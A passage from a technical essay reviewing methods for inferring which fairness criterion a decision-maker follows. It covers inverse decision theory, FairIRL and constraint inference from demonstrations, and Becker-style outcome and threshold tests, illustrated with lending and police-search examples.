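- A lender that looks only at income and has a c of 0.5. It accepts everyone whose income goes with an average chance of at least 0.5, which means 0.6 in Group A and 0.4 in Group B.

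Laidlaw and Russell's method, applied to the full chance of repaying, would give parameters of 0.6 and 0.4 for all three lenders. This would be correct only for the lender with separate costs. The other two care equally about a default in either group.

Equal opportunity would also lead to unequal cut-offs here, at about 0.56 and 0.43 for a lender with a c of 0.5. An observer who knew only that the cut-off was higher in Group A could not tell which of the two criteria the lender was following. The exact values would be more informative, because cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4 give true positive rates of 67% in Group A and 75% in Group B, which fails equal opportunity. But to distinguish those cut-offs from 0.56 and 0.43, the observer would have to estimate each to within about 0.01, which takes roughly 350 decisions per group.

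In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied algorithms for deciding which defendants to detain before trial. They proved that the policy that best balances safety against the costs of detention applies one risk cut-off to everybody. If the policy must also satisfy either demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best version generally has a different cut-off for each group, and the values of the cut-offs depend on which criterion it must satisfy. The proof assumes that defendants' risks cover the whole range from 0 to 1 without gaps.

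*FairRR* (2024) gives explicit formulas, which simplify to the ones below when c is 0.5. Here n is the share of all applicants who belong to the group, k is the share of all applicants who belong to the group and are qualified, and t is a number that one adjusts until the rates match.

| Criterion | Cut-off in Group A | Cut-off in Group B | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
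| Demographic parity | 0.5 + t / (2n) | 0.5 − t / (2n) | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| Equal opportunity | k / (2k − t) | k / (2k + t) | 0.56 and 0.43 |

The formulas differ because accepting one more person always raises a group's acceptance rate by the same amount, but raises its true positive rate in proportion to that person's chance of being qualified. Under demographic parity, the smaller group's cut-off moves further from 0.5.

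Equal cut-offs would not rule out a fairness criterion, either. The demographic-parity lender could use a single cut-off for the two hundred applicants. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) proves that this is possible whenever the groups' acceptance rates under the most accurate policy already differ by no more than the permitted gap.

An observer who assumes that cut-offs reflect the costs of errors might misread a clinic's motives. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), diabetes screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. To screen the same share of every racial and ethnic group, a clinic would have to lower the cut-off for White patients to about 1%. The observer would then wrongly conclude that the clinic was less worried about needless tests for White patients.

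### Mistaken beliefs and imperfect decisions

The method also assumes the lender judges each applicant's chance correctly. Suppose a lender has a c of 0.5 for everyone but underestimates every Group B applicant's chance by 0.1. It will reject people in Group B whose true chance is below 0.6, as if it had accurate beliefs and a c of 0.6 for that group. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) notes a similar difficulty in studies of perception, where people's prior beliefs and costs can be hard to separate.

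An observer can at least ask a language model for its beliefs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for the probability of events such as a student dropping out, then stated the cost of each kind of error and asked the models to decide. The correct cut-off follows from the costs by the same formula as c. The models often acted against their stated probabilities, and they also changed those probabilities when given the costs. The point where an untrained small model's decisions switch would therefore be a poor guide to the costs it was given. Training made the models much more consistent, and earlier tests had found the largest models fairly consistent already.

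Laidlaw and Russell show that c can be impossible to recover, even from unlimited data, if we assume only that a decision-maker comes close to minimizing its losses. This is because a lender that sees few borderline applicants can misjudge all of them without adding much to its losses. A related problem arises when a loan officer is still learning the job. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that some methods can recover a person's goals from watching them improve over time, under certain assumptions about how they learn, but that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

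Perhaps the most demanding assumption is that the observer knows every applicant's chance of repaying. A bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so its repayment records stop at the cut-off, which is where the observer most needs them. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that the bank may also have less data on groups that lenders have excluded in the past. The observer cannot rely on average outcomes among accepted applicants instead. Lu and Smits (2026) show in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* that these averages can differ between two groups with the same cut-off and the same distribution of true values, just because the decision-maker assesses one group less accurately.

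Threshold tests try to estimate risks and cut-offs together by assuming that the risks in each group follow a curve of a known general shape. In *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, Yuan and Ye (2026) developed a version for police stops, where the cut-off is how likely someone must seem to be carrying contraband before an officer stops them. It compares stops made at similar times of day in daylight and in darkness, when officers find it harder to see a person's race. Yuan and Ye assume that the risks are the same in both conditions and that cut-offs are no higher in the dark. In simulations, their test detected more of the biased police precincts than the standard test did, but estimated the cut-offs less accurately. Both tests indicated that police favoured White people in about 146,000 stops in New York City between 2008 and 2012.

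Yuan and Ye acknowledge that the result depends on the assumed curve. One of their other assumptions is weaker than they suggest. They argue that if every group's cut-off is lower after dark, the cut-offs must also move closer together, but two groups that both have a cut-off of 0.5 by day could have cut-offs of 0.45 and 0.3 after dark.

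## The case for inference from demonstrations: recovering weights on a list of criteria

Inverse decision theory estimates how much a decision-maker wants to avoid errors in each group, and a difference between groups can fit several fairness criteria. An observer could instead list criteria and estimate how much weight the decision-maker gives to each. Researchers have tried this with inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods for inferring someone's goals from their actions.

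In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and a system learns to maximise it. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem of finding the reward from an expert's behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, Ng and Russell hoped to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a goal without writing it by hand. A reward can also apply where nobody has seen the expert act. For example, a driver's preferences for speed and safety still apply on an unfamiliar road, unlike a record of the driver's past turns.

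Most methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features. They look for weights under which the best behaviour has the same average features as the expert's. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that these weights are not unique. Even setting every weight to zero fits, because every behaviour is then equally good.

### How FairIRL works

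Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to group fairness. They imagine a university admissions board with a reputation for fairness, whose past decisions could supply a standard for other institutions. Their method, FairIRL, needs each person's protected attribute, the rest of their file, their outcome and the expert's decision. It gives a reward to a whole set of decisions, for example:

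R = w₁ × accuracy − w₂ × |gap in acceptance rates| − w₃ × |gap in true positive rates|

Accuracy is the share of people the expert classified correctly, accepting the qualified and rejecting the unqualified. A large w₂ means the expert cares a lot about demographic parity, and a large w₃ means the same for equal opportunity.

The experiments used twelve measures. One was accuracy, and three were parity between the groups in acceptance rates, true positive rates and true negative rates (the share of unqualified people rejected). The other eight were each group's acceptance rate, rejection rate, true positive rate and true negative rate. FairIRL searches for the weights in a loop:

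1. It calculates the twelve measures for the expert's decisions, which gives a point in twelve-dimensional space.
2. It calculates the same measures for a random classifier, meaning an arbitrary rule for accepting and rejecting people.
3. It finds the flat surface, or hyperplane, that separates the expert's point from the learner's by the widest margin. The direction perpendicular to this surface supplies the weights.
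4. It finds the classifier that earns the highest reward under those weights, adds that classifier's point to the learner's side, and returns to step 3.

The weights therefore point in the direction where the expert does better than every classifier tried so far. The loop stops when the margin becomes very small or starts to grow. In Blandin and Kash's tests, the margin settled within 15 rounds.

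Step 4 uses a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Its variables are the shares of each type of applicant to accept. Accuracy and the rates for each group are linear in these shares, but parity measures are not, because they contain an absolute value. For a gap g, −|g| is the smaller of g and −g, so Blandin and Kash replace it with a variable m that can be no greater than either. Maximizing the weighted sum then raises m to −|g|, but only if the weight on parity is positive.

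Equal opportunity fits into the program because the denominator of its rates, the number of qualified people in each group, is fixed. FairIRL cannot put a weight on predictive parity because its denominator, the number of people accepted, changes with the decisions. FairIRL cannot represent calibration either.

A further constraint prevents the learner from using the outcome. The records show who turned out to be qualified, but the expert had to decide without knowing. If the learner could use the outcomes, it would accept exactly the qualified people, and all of the expert's mistakes would look deliberate. Blandin and Kash therefore require the classifier to treat people with the same file alike, whatever their outcomes. Their printed formula equates the numbers of decisions, though they presumably meant the rates. The numbers could be equal only if exactly half of the people with each file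 were qualified.

### What the experiments found

Blandin and Kash ran 25 trials, each on a different random sample of 25,000 records. They trained the experts on 40% of the records, recorded the experts' decisions on another 30% for FairIRL to learn from, and compared the results on the remaining 30%.

The four experts were algorithms. Two adjusted a trained model's decisions using the method of Hardt and colleagues, one to meet demographic parity and the other to meet equal opportunity. The third reduced violations of equalized odds during training. The fourth followed bounded group loss, which keeps each group's prediction error within a set limit.

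Two of the datasets, Adult and the larger ACSIncome, concern people's incomes, with race (white or non-white) as the protected attribute. The third, Boston Housing, concerns whether a district's home values are above the median, and the protected attribute is whether the district has an above-median share of Black residents.

For comparison, Blandin and Kash also trained ordinary models to predict each expert's decisions directly, which is called behavioural cloning. *Superhuman Fairness* (2023) presents a more ambitious form of imitation that tries to outperform the demonstrations on measures of accuracy and fairness. Blandin and Kash point out that this method does not recover the demonstrator's aims, so it cannot be used to apply those aims in a new setting.

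| Expert's criterion | Weights learned on Adult | Weights from Massachusetts, used in Mississippi | Weights from Adult, used on Boston Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Prominent weight on demographic parity | Closer to the expert than cloning, and fairer than the expert on some measures | Very similar to the expert |
| Equal opportunity | High weight on equal opportunity | Closer to the expert than cloning, and fairer than the expert on some measures | Very similar to the expert |
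| Equalized odds | "Polarizing" weights on parity in true positive and true negative rates | Closer than cloning, except on predictive parity and its counterpart for rejected people | Decent |
| Bounded group loss | No distinct pattern | Closer than cloning, with the same exceptions | Decent |

The criteria of the first two experts were clear in the weights. The result for equalized odds is harder to interpret. Blandin and Kash consider it a match because they take parity in false positive rates to be one minus parity in true negative rates. But the two parities are equal, because a group's false positive rate is one minus its true negative rate, so the gap between groups is the same size for both rates. An expert following equalized odds should have positive weights on both parity measures. If "polarizing" means that one weight was high and the other negative, the learned reward would favour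 a gap that the expert was trying to close.

The same identity weakens another test. Blandin and Kash also compared the classifiers on four measures outside the list, to see whether FairIRL had learned more than the measures it was matching. Two of these, parity in false positive rates and parity in false negative rates, are already on the list as parity in true negative and true positive rates. Only the two predictive parity measures were new, and those are the ones on which FairIRL did worse than cloning in Mississippi for two of the four experts.

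On Adult itself, FairIRL matched every expert more closely than cloning did, except the one following bounded group loss. Blandin and Kash suggest that FairIRL departed from this expert to gain on other dimensions of fairness. A simpler explanation is that the expert's criterion was not on the list.

The move from Massachusetts to Mississippi was meant to test whether the weights would still work in a different population, since incomes in Massachusetts are much higher. But the comparison favoured FairIRL, which trained its classifier on Mississippi's own records, including people's actual incomes, whereas the clone had seen only decisions about people in Massachusetts. FairIRL would probably have kept some of its advantage even with the wrong fairness weights. Swapping the weights between experts would have been a better test. If the weights learned from the equal-opportunity expert reproduced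 the demographic-parity expert just as well, they would contain little information about either expert.

Cloning could not be used in the move from Adult to Boston Housing, because a model built to take data about a person cannot process data about a district. The first two experts' weights succeeded here, which is the best evidence that weights can carry a criterion from one domain to another. But the weights for bounded group loss also performed decently, although they had no recognizable pattern. Decent performance on the new data therefore does not show that FairIRL had identified the criterion.

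### What "recovery" means here

Each of the first three experts was an algorithm built to follow a criterion that was on the list, either as a single measure or as a pair. The experiments show that a criterion can visibly affect the weights under these conditions. Because all four experts had a fairness criterion, the experiments do not show what FairIRL would produce for a decision-maker without one.

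In the example of the two hundred loan applicants, the cut-off lender, which has no fairness criterion, accepts the same people as the lenders that follow demographic parity and equal opportunity, so FairIRL would receive identical records from all three. Suppose it uses only the three measures in the formula above, and its random starting classifier tosses a coin for each applicant. The recorded decisions are 75% accurate and the coin's are 50% accurate, and neither has any gap between groups. They differ only in accuracy, so FairIRL puts all the weight on accuracy. The best classifier under that weight reproduces the recorded decisions exactly, so the search ends.

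Suppose instead that the starting classifier happens to accept everyone in Group A and nobody in Group B. It is 60% accurate, and its gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity are both 100 percentage points. It differs from the expert by 0.15 in accuracy and by 1 on each fairness measure, so about 93% of the weight goes on the two fairness measures. These weights also reproduce the lender's decisions exactly. Depending on the starting classifier, FairIRL would therefore infer from the same hundred loans either that the lender cared only about accuracy or that it cared mostly about fairness.

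Real populations usually contain more kinds of applicants, which narrows the range of weights that fit the decisions, but some of the ambiguity comes from how linear programs work. The best solution usually lies at a corner of the set of possible solutions and stays the best while the weights vary within some range. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) explains that seeing the same decision again does not shrink this range, and proposes reporting the whole range instead of a single set of weights.

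It is especially hard to assign a weight to a decision-maker that follows a criterion strictly. In the population where chances of repaying run evenly from 0.2 to 1 in Group A and from 0 to 0.8 in Group B, suppose accuracy has a weight of 1. A demographic parity weight of 0.05 then leads to cut-offs of 0.55 for Group A and 0.45 for Group B, which close only half of the gap in acceptance rates. A weight of 0.1 closes it completely, and so does any larger weight. A lender that insists on parity however much accuracy it loses would therefore make decisions that fit a weight of 0.1, but that weight describes a lender that would give up parity if it meant losing slightly more accuracy.

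Having twelve measures makes the problem worse, because they are not independent. If we know the size and base rate of each group, the true positive and true negative rates of the two groups determine all twelve. Among the two hundred applicants, for example:

accuracy = 0.3 × TPR(A) + 0.2 × TNR(A) + 0.2 × TPR(B) + 0.3 × TNR(B)

Here TPR and TNR are a group's true positive and true negative rates. A reward for accuracy and a reward based on these four weighted rates give every possible policy the same score, so the two can't be distinguished by observing decisions about these applicants. In a new population where only 20% of each group were qualified, a cut-off of 0.5 in both groups would still maximize the accuracy reward, but maximizing the weighted-rate reward would require cut-offs of 0.14 in Group A and 0.27 in Group B. If the lender was maximizing accuracy but a learner had inferred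 the weighted-rate reward, the learner would start to treat the groups differently, which the lender did not want.

Blandin and Kash acknowledge as a limitation that several rewards can explain the same behaviour, which makes it harder to apply a fairness objective consistently in new domains. They also warn that FairIRL may learn an expert's biases along with the expert's principles, and note that its performance varied between datasets and experts.

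### Choosing a constraint instead of weights

An earlier method avoids weights by assuming that the expert obeys exactly one constraint from a short list. In *Learning to Generate Fair Clusters from Demonstrations*, Galhotra, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) studied clustering, the task of sorting similar records into a fixed number of groups. They worried that a designer might specify the wrong fairness constraint and not notice, because it gives the same results as the intended one on test data from California. The two constraints might then give different results when someone uses the system in Texas.

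The list has three kinds of constraint. Group fairness keeps each demographic group's share of every cluster between two limits. Equal representation spreads people with a given characteristic evenly across clusters. Interpretability requires most members of a cluster to share a characteristic. In each demonstration, the expert shows which of a few randomly chosen records belong together.

A single demonstration can easily mislead. In an example from Galhotra and colleagues, the true clusters are balanced, with two red and two blue members in one and one of each in the other. If the expert happens to pick the three red records, the demonstration consists of two all-red clusters, and the expert seems to want clusters of a single colour.

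The algorithm therefore pools the demonstrations first, merging the closest clusters until it has the right number. For each constraint on the list, it estimates from these merged clusters how strict the limit must be. It then clusters the whole dataset under each constraint and picks the constraint whose clusters most often match the expert's decisions about which pairs of records belong together.

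Galhotra and colleagues prove that, with enough random demonstrations, the algorithm very probably estimates the limit to within a small percentage. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of records, so squaring the size of the dataset doubles it. The demonstrations must either show which cluster each record belongs to or come from clearly separated clusters. The proof covers only the accuracy of the estimated limit for the true constraint. It does not establish what the observer most needs to know, that every other constraint on the list would fit the demonstrations less well.

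In experiments on bank marketing, income and crime data, the algorithm found the right constraint and limit from a few dozen demonstrations or fewer, with five records in each. It took about a minute, whereas trying every possible limit took more than an hour and a half. If several constraints would have produced the same demonstrations, Galhotra and colleagues counted any of them as correct, though they report that this never happened with more than five demonstrations. The estimates became inaccurate when the expert was four times as likely to pick records from one demographic group as from another. As with FairIRL, algorithms generated the expert's answers, and the researchers left a study with people for later.

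Each decision can reveal more when the candidates are limited to a single family of rules. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a policymaker compares policies by a kind of average of everyone's welfare, with one parameter, p, that sets how much the worst-off count. When p is 1, the policymaker cares about total welfare, and as p falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person matters. Suppose the policymaker must choose between giving one person 3 units of welfare and another 0, or giving them 1 each. For positive p, the first option's average is 3 × 2^(−1/p) and the second's is 1, so someone who picks the equal split must have a p below about 0.63. The paper shows that a modest number of such comparisons is enough to predict a policymaker's future choices well, even with some errors in the data. The method concerns fairness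 in sharing welfare among individuals, and the observer must already know how much each policy benefits each person.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

More recent work keeps the list of candidates but checks more directly whether the learned weights are right. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that weigh several values against each other, then compared the agents' true weights with the learned ones.

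In one simulation, firefighters weighed professionalism against proximity. The method recovered their weights almost perfectly. In the other, drivers crossing a road network based on Shanghai's weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced every driver's choice of route, apart from ties, but often got the weights wrong:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
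| A driver's true weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

This driver gave no weight to sustainability, but the method assigned it about 15%. Fast roads in the simulation also save fuel, so a driver who wants to save time and one who wants to save fuel often take the same route. More data would not have helped, because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues calculated how often each driver would make each choice instead of estimating it from a sample of trips. Fairness criteria can also be correlated, as demographic parity and equal opportunity are among the two hundred applicants.

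In *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) studied fairness, by which they mean how much agents care about one another's rewards. Their simulated cooks worked in pairs to deliver soup. One cared only about its own deliveries, another cared half as much about its partner's as about its own, and a third cared equally about both. When the learner saw all three possible pairings, its estimates converged on the correct values. With only two cooks, who always worked together, its estimates were worse than random guesses even after many demonstrations.

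These results suggest that the variety of situations matters more than the number of decisions. Rewards that fit the same demonstrations may call for different behaviour elsewhere, so Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose averaging those behaviours. Applied to lenders, this would blend the candidate criteria without revealing which one a lender follows. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes choosing the most informative environments in which to watch the expert, because under standard assumptions two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward.

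## The case that decision-makers pursue other aims and only appear to follow a criterion

FairIRL chooses among aims that consist of accuracy and fairness measures. Economists who study discrimination usually assume different aims. A lender wants profit, a judge wants to keep the public safe, and an employer may also dislike a group. Each acts on beliefs about the people they assess, and those beliefs may be wrong. On this view, the acceptance and error rates in the records are by-products of these aims and beliefs, so they can occur without anyone choosing them.

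Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, argues that most fairness criteria measure how far decisions depart from maximum profit. Suppose an employer knows nothing about applicants except their group, and the people it hires from one group turn out to be more productive. The employer could earn more by hiring more people from that group and fewer from the other, so a failure of predictive parity is a sign of lost profit. Kasy considers this a defect in the criteria, because they protect the employer's interests instead of the applicants'.

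Kasy also proves that the gaps in true positive rates, false positive rates and predictive parity all shrink to zero as profits approach those of an employer with perfect foresight. Demographic parity is the exception. For equal opportunity, the result in terms of loans is:

gap in true positive rates ≤ R / min(c, 1 − c) × (1 / P(A = a, Y = 1) + 1 / P(A = b, Y = 1))

Here R is the average loss per applicant compared with perfect foresight, and c is the loss parameter. The lender with two hundred applicants makes 50 mistakes. If c is 0.5, each mistake adds a loss of 0.5, so R is 0.125 and the right-hand side is about 2.1. No gap can exceed 1, so the formula rules out no gap for this lender, even though the lender is making the best decisions it can with its information. Kasy's result is therefore useful only for decision-makers who are nearly always right.

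With less information, an employer that cares only about its payoff can produce large gaps between groups. Patty and Penn's *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* gives an example in which half of the men and half of the women who apply for a job are qualified, and half of each group passes a test. The test is more reliable for men. Of the men who pass, 80% are qualified, compared with 60% of the women who pass. The employer gains 1 from a qualified worker and loses 2 from an unqualified one, so it hires anyone with at least a two-thirds chance of being qualified. This means it hires every man who passes and no women. Its beliefs are accurate and it has no preference between men and women, yet it hires 80% of the qualified men and none of the qualified women.

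Economists distinguish statistical discrimination, which uses group membership as evidence about an individual, from taste-based discrimination, which comes from a dislike of the group. Patty and Penn note that the beliefs behind statistical discrimination can be self-fulfilling. If an employer expects nobody in a group to have a skill, people in that group have no reason to acquire it.

### Becker's outcome test

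The economist Gary Becker proposed a way to detect taste-based discrimination from the results of decisions. A lender that dislikes a group will lend to its members only if they are unusually good risks, so they should repay their loans more often than the lender's other borrowers. An observer can check this by comparing the groups' repayment rates among accepted applicants, without data on rejected applicants. Predictive parity is based on the same comparison, but Becker used it to learn about the lender's motives.

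The cut-off lender required all two hundred loan applicants to have at least a 0.5 chance of repaying. Among the people it accepted, 90% repay in Group A and 60% in Group B, so the outcome test would wrongly suggest that the lender discriminated against Group A. Becker's reasoning applies to borderline borrowers, but these repayment rates are averages over everyone above the cut-off, and Group A's borrowers are further above it on average. This is the problem of infra-marginality.

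Passing the test is no more informative. Suppose defaults cost the lender less and c falls to 0.25. The lender now accepts all 100 people in Group A, of whom 60 repay, and the same 50 people in Group B, of whom 30 repay. Both groups have a repayment rate of 60%, so the lender passes, although its attitude to the two groups has not changed. A lender that required a 0.3 chance of repayment from Group A and a 0.6 chance from Group B would make identical decisions and would also pass.

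Adding acceptance rates to the comparison does not fully solve the problem. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) describe two hypothetical situations in which police stop drivers and search those who seem likely enough to be carrying contraband. A lower cut-off is the worse treatment here, because police search drivers on weaker suspicion.

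| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drivers searched, both situations | 71% | 64% |
| Share of searches that find contraband, both situations | 39% | 44% |
| Cut-off in the first situation | 30% | 35% |
| Cut-off in the second situation | 30% | 25% |

The police search red drivers more often and find something less often when they do, which looks like discrimination against red drivers. In the first situation, the police do discriminate against them. In the second, the police are harder on blue drivers, but blue drivers vary more in how suspicious they seem. The police can easily rule out many of them, which lowers the search rate, and can be fairly sure of finding something on others, which raises the success rate.

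### Estimating the cut-offs

Simoiu and colleagues developed the original threshold test to get around this problem, and applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. Each racial group in each department has three unknowns: the average chance that a driver is carrying contraband, how much that chance varies between drivers, and the cut-off. The records contain only two numbers for each group, the search rate and the success rate. Across 100 departments and four racial groups, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 known numbers.

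The test relies on assumptions to make up the difference. It assumes that the risks in each group follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, whose average and spread each combine one effect for race with one for the department. These assumptions reduce the number of unknowns to 606. They also mean that if the odds of carrying contraband are twice as high for one group as for another in one town, they must be twice as high in every town.

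The estimated cut-offs were 15% for white drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. In Raleigh, police found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, which would suggest bias against white drivers under the outcome test. But the estimated cut-offs there were 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests the opposite. Simoiu and colleagues point out that searches of Black drivers were more often prompted by contraband in plain view, which would explain the higher success rate.

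Goel later became more critical of threshold tests. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) say that these tests are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not identify the estimates. They propose a simpler test, which detects discrimination in lending only if a group receives loans less often and repays them more often.

If Group B's applicants receive loans less often than Group A's, but its borrowers repay more often, an observer can conclude that the lender holds Group B to a higher standard. Without a higher standard, Group B's applicants would receive loans at least as often if they were better risks overall, and its borrowers would repay no more often if the applicants were worse risks.

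This proof needs a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio property. Group B's share of the applicants must either keep rising or keep falling as one moves from the worst risks to the best. The condition holds in the first police situation above and fails in the second, where blue drivers are overrepresented at both extremes. Both situations have the same search and success rates, so an observer could not check the condition from those rates. Gaebler and Goel found that it held approximately for estimated risks in lending, law school admissions, bail and policing. When they applied their test to 2.8 million police stops in California in 2022, it indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 of 56 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32.

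*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) applies the same test to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that makes its rejected papers public. It studies 10,416 papers with borderline scores, which area chairs (senior reviewers) had to accept or reject. At equal scores, area chairs accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. If they were holding these papers to a higher standard, the papers should have done better afterwards, for instance in citations. Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable sign of this across 27 comparisons of accepted and rejected papers.

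But they don't conclude that the area chairs were even-handed. Authors are supposed to be anonymous at ICLR, yet the gap was 3.4 points for papers that had already appeared online under their authors' names and 0.2 points for the rest. Area chairs may have been treating a famous institution as evidence of quality. If that evidence is accurate, borderline papers from both groups will turn out equally good, and an outcome test will show no difference. The area chairs could therefore pass the test while using authors' identities, which anonymous review is meant to prevent.

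Outcome tests can mislead even when the observer compares only borderline cases. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2024), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, show that the tests are logically valid only if the measured outcome is tightly linked to the decision. Suppose a bank values both repayment and the future business a customer might bring. Its borderline applicants from one group might be less likely to repay but likely to bring more future business than those from the other group. Repayment rates would then differ between the two sets of borderline applicants even if the bank applied the same standard to everyone.

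According to *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, a test of borderline cases can still reject the hypothesis that a decision-maker ranks people by an accurate prediction of a particular outcome. If a bank says it considers only the chance of repayment, but repayment rates differ between groups of its borderline borrowers, then either the claim is untrue or the bank's predictions are inaccurate.

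### Prejudice or mistaken belief

Observers who know the cut-offs exactly still face the problem that mistaken beliefs can look like prejudice. Suppose a lender requires a 0.5 chance of repaying from Group A and, in effect, a 0.6 chance from Group B. Many combinations of aims and beliefs would produce this, including four in which the lender judges Group A correctly:

| Loss parameter for Group B | The lender's estimate of each Group B applicant's chance | Lowest true chance it accepts |
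|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 too high | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | Accurate | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 too low | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 too low | 0.6 |

The first two lenders are prejudiced against Group B, the third is only mistaken, and the fourth favours Group B but has a very low opinion of its finances. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) calls the full set of such combinations of preference and belief an isodiscrimination curve. Sending a lender identical applications from both groups can show which curve it is on, but not where on the curve. Repayment data can show the position only if the observer assumes the lender's beliefs are accurate.

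Economists have mostly assumed that decision-makers' beliefs are accurate. Bohren and colleagues reviewed papers on discrimination published in ten journals between 1990 and 2018. About 62% discussed whether the discrimination was taste-based or statistical, but fewer than 7% allowed for inaccurate beliefs in their analysis. An analysis that ignores inaccurate beliefs would classify the third lender as prejudiced.

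If the four lenders were given accurate figures, the first would raise its cut-off to 0.7, the second would not change, the third would start treating the groups alike, and the fourth would lower its cut-off for Group B to 0.4, below the one for Group A. An observer who had classified all four as opponents of Group B would be badly wrong about two of them. Bohren and colleagues suggest asking decision-makers what they believe or varying what they know, because their decisions alone do not distinguish these cases.

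### Calibration as a by-product of accuracy

Machine-learning models give a clear example of a fairness criterion arising from another aim. Developers usually train a model to make its predictions as accurate as possible, with no fairness requirement. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that such training tends to produce calibration within groups. If L is the model's average squared error and L* is the error of the best possible score, which uses the whole file and the protected attribute, then:

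calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(L − L*)

The calibration gap is the average difference between a person's score and the true rate of Y = 1 among people with that score in their group. If the model's squared error exceeds the best possible by at most 0.0001, the gap is at most 0.04. To halve this limit, the developers would have to cut the excess error to a quarter. Liu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no learning method can do substantially better.

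Accuracy has the opposite effect on equalized odds. The corresponding condition for scores, called separation, requires people with the same outcome to have the same distribution of scores in each group. Liu and colleagues show that the most accurate score must violate separation by at least a certain amount when base rates differ and outcomes are partly unpredictable. If each of the two hundred loan applicants is scored by their true chance of repaying, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but qualified applicants average 0.75 in Group A and 0.5 in Group B. The actual separation gap is 0.07, exactly the minimum that their formula gives for this population.

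Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in the Adult income data. An ordinary model was close to calibrated by race and gender, and leaving those attributes out of the data made little difference. With more training data, the calibration gap shrank but the separation gap did not.

Calibrated scores are therefore weak evidence that anyone was aiming for fairness. In 2016, ProPublica reported that a widely used score for predicting reoffending had different false positive rates for Black and white defendants. The company that made the score replied that the rates differed because the scores were calibrated within each racial group. That may have been a good defence of the scores, but a company that cared only about accurate predictions could have given the same one.

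An observer can learn more from a failure of calibration. Calibration is guaranteed only with a flexible model, plenty of data and a file that roughly indicates group membership. The lender in an earlier example looked only at income, although at every income Group A's chance of repaying was 0.1 above average and Group B's was 0.1 below. Its scores would be wrong by 0.1 for everyone, however much data it had. An observer who found this gap could conclude that the lender was missing or ignoring something relevant, but could not tell whether it did so on principle.

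### One aim, two criteria

Decision-makers may also disagree about whether the records are biased. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, distinguish what a decision-maker wants to know, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, from what the records contain, such as whether the police will arrest them again. They consider two possible assumptions, or worldviews. One, "We're All Equal", is that the trait the decision-maker cares about is equally common in both groups, even if the records show a difference. The other, "WYSIWYG" (what you see is what you get), is that the records are accurate.

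Now suppose two decision-makers have the same aim, which is that the gap between groups in acceptance rates should be no larger than the gap in the real trait. Yeom and Tschantz call a violation of this "disparity amplification". For someone who believes that the groups are equal, the permitted gap is zero, so the aim requires demographic parity. For someone who trusts the records, the permitted gap is the difference in base rates, and equalized odds will keep the decisions within it, because under equalized odds:

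gap in acceptance rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates

The term in brackets cannot be more than 1. These two people disagree about police records, though an observer might think they have different principles of fairness. Better evidence about arrests could lead one of them to switch criteria without changing their values.

The argument is harder to make in reverse, from decisions to worldviews. The original decisions about the two hundred applicants fail equalized odds, but they have no gap in acceptance rates, so they avoid disparity amplification under both worldviews. Someone who trusted the records could therefore make these decisions while aiming to avoid disparity amplification.

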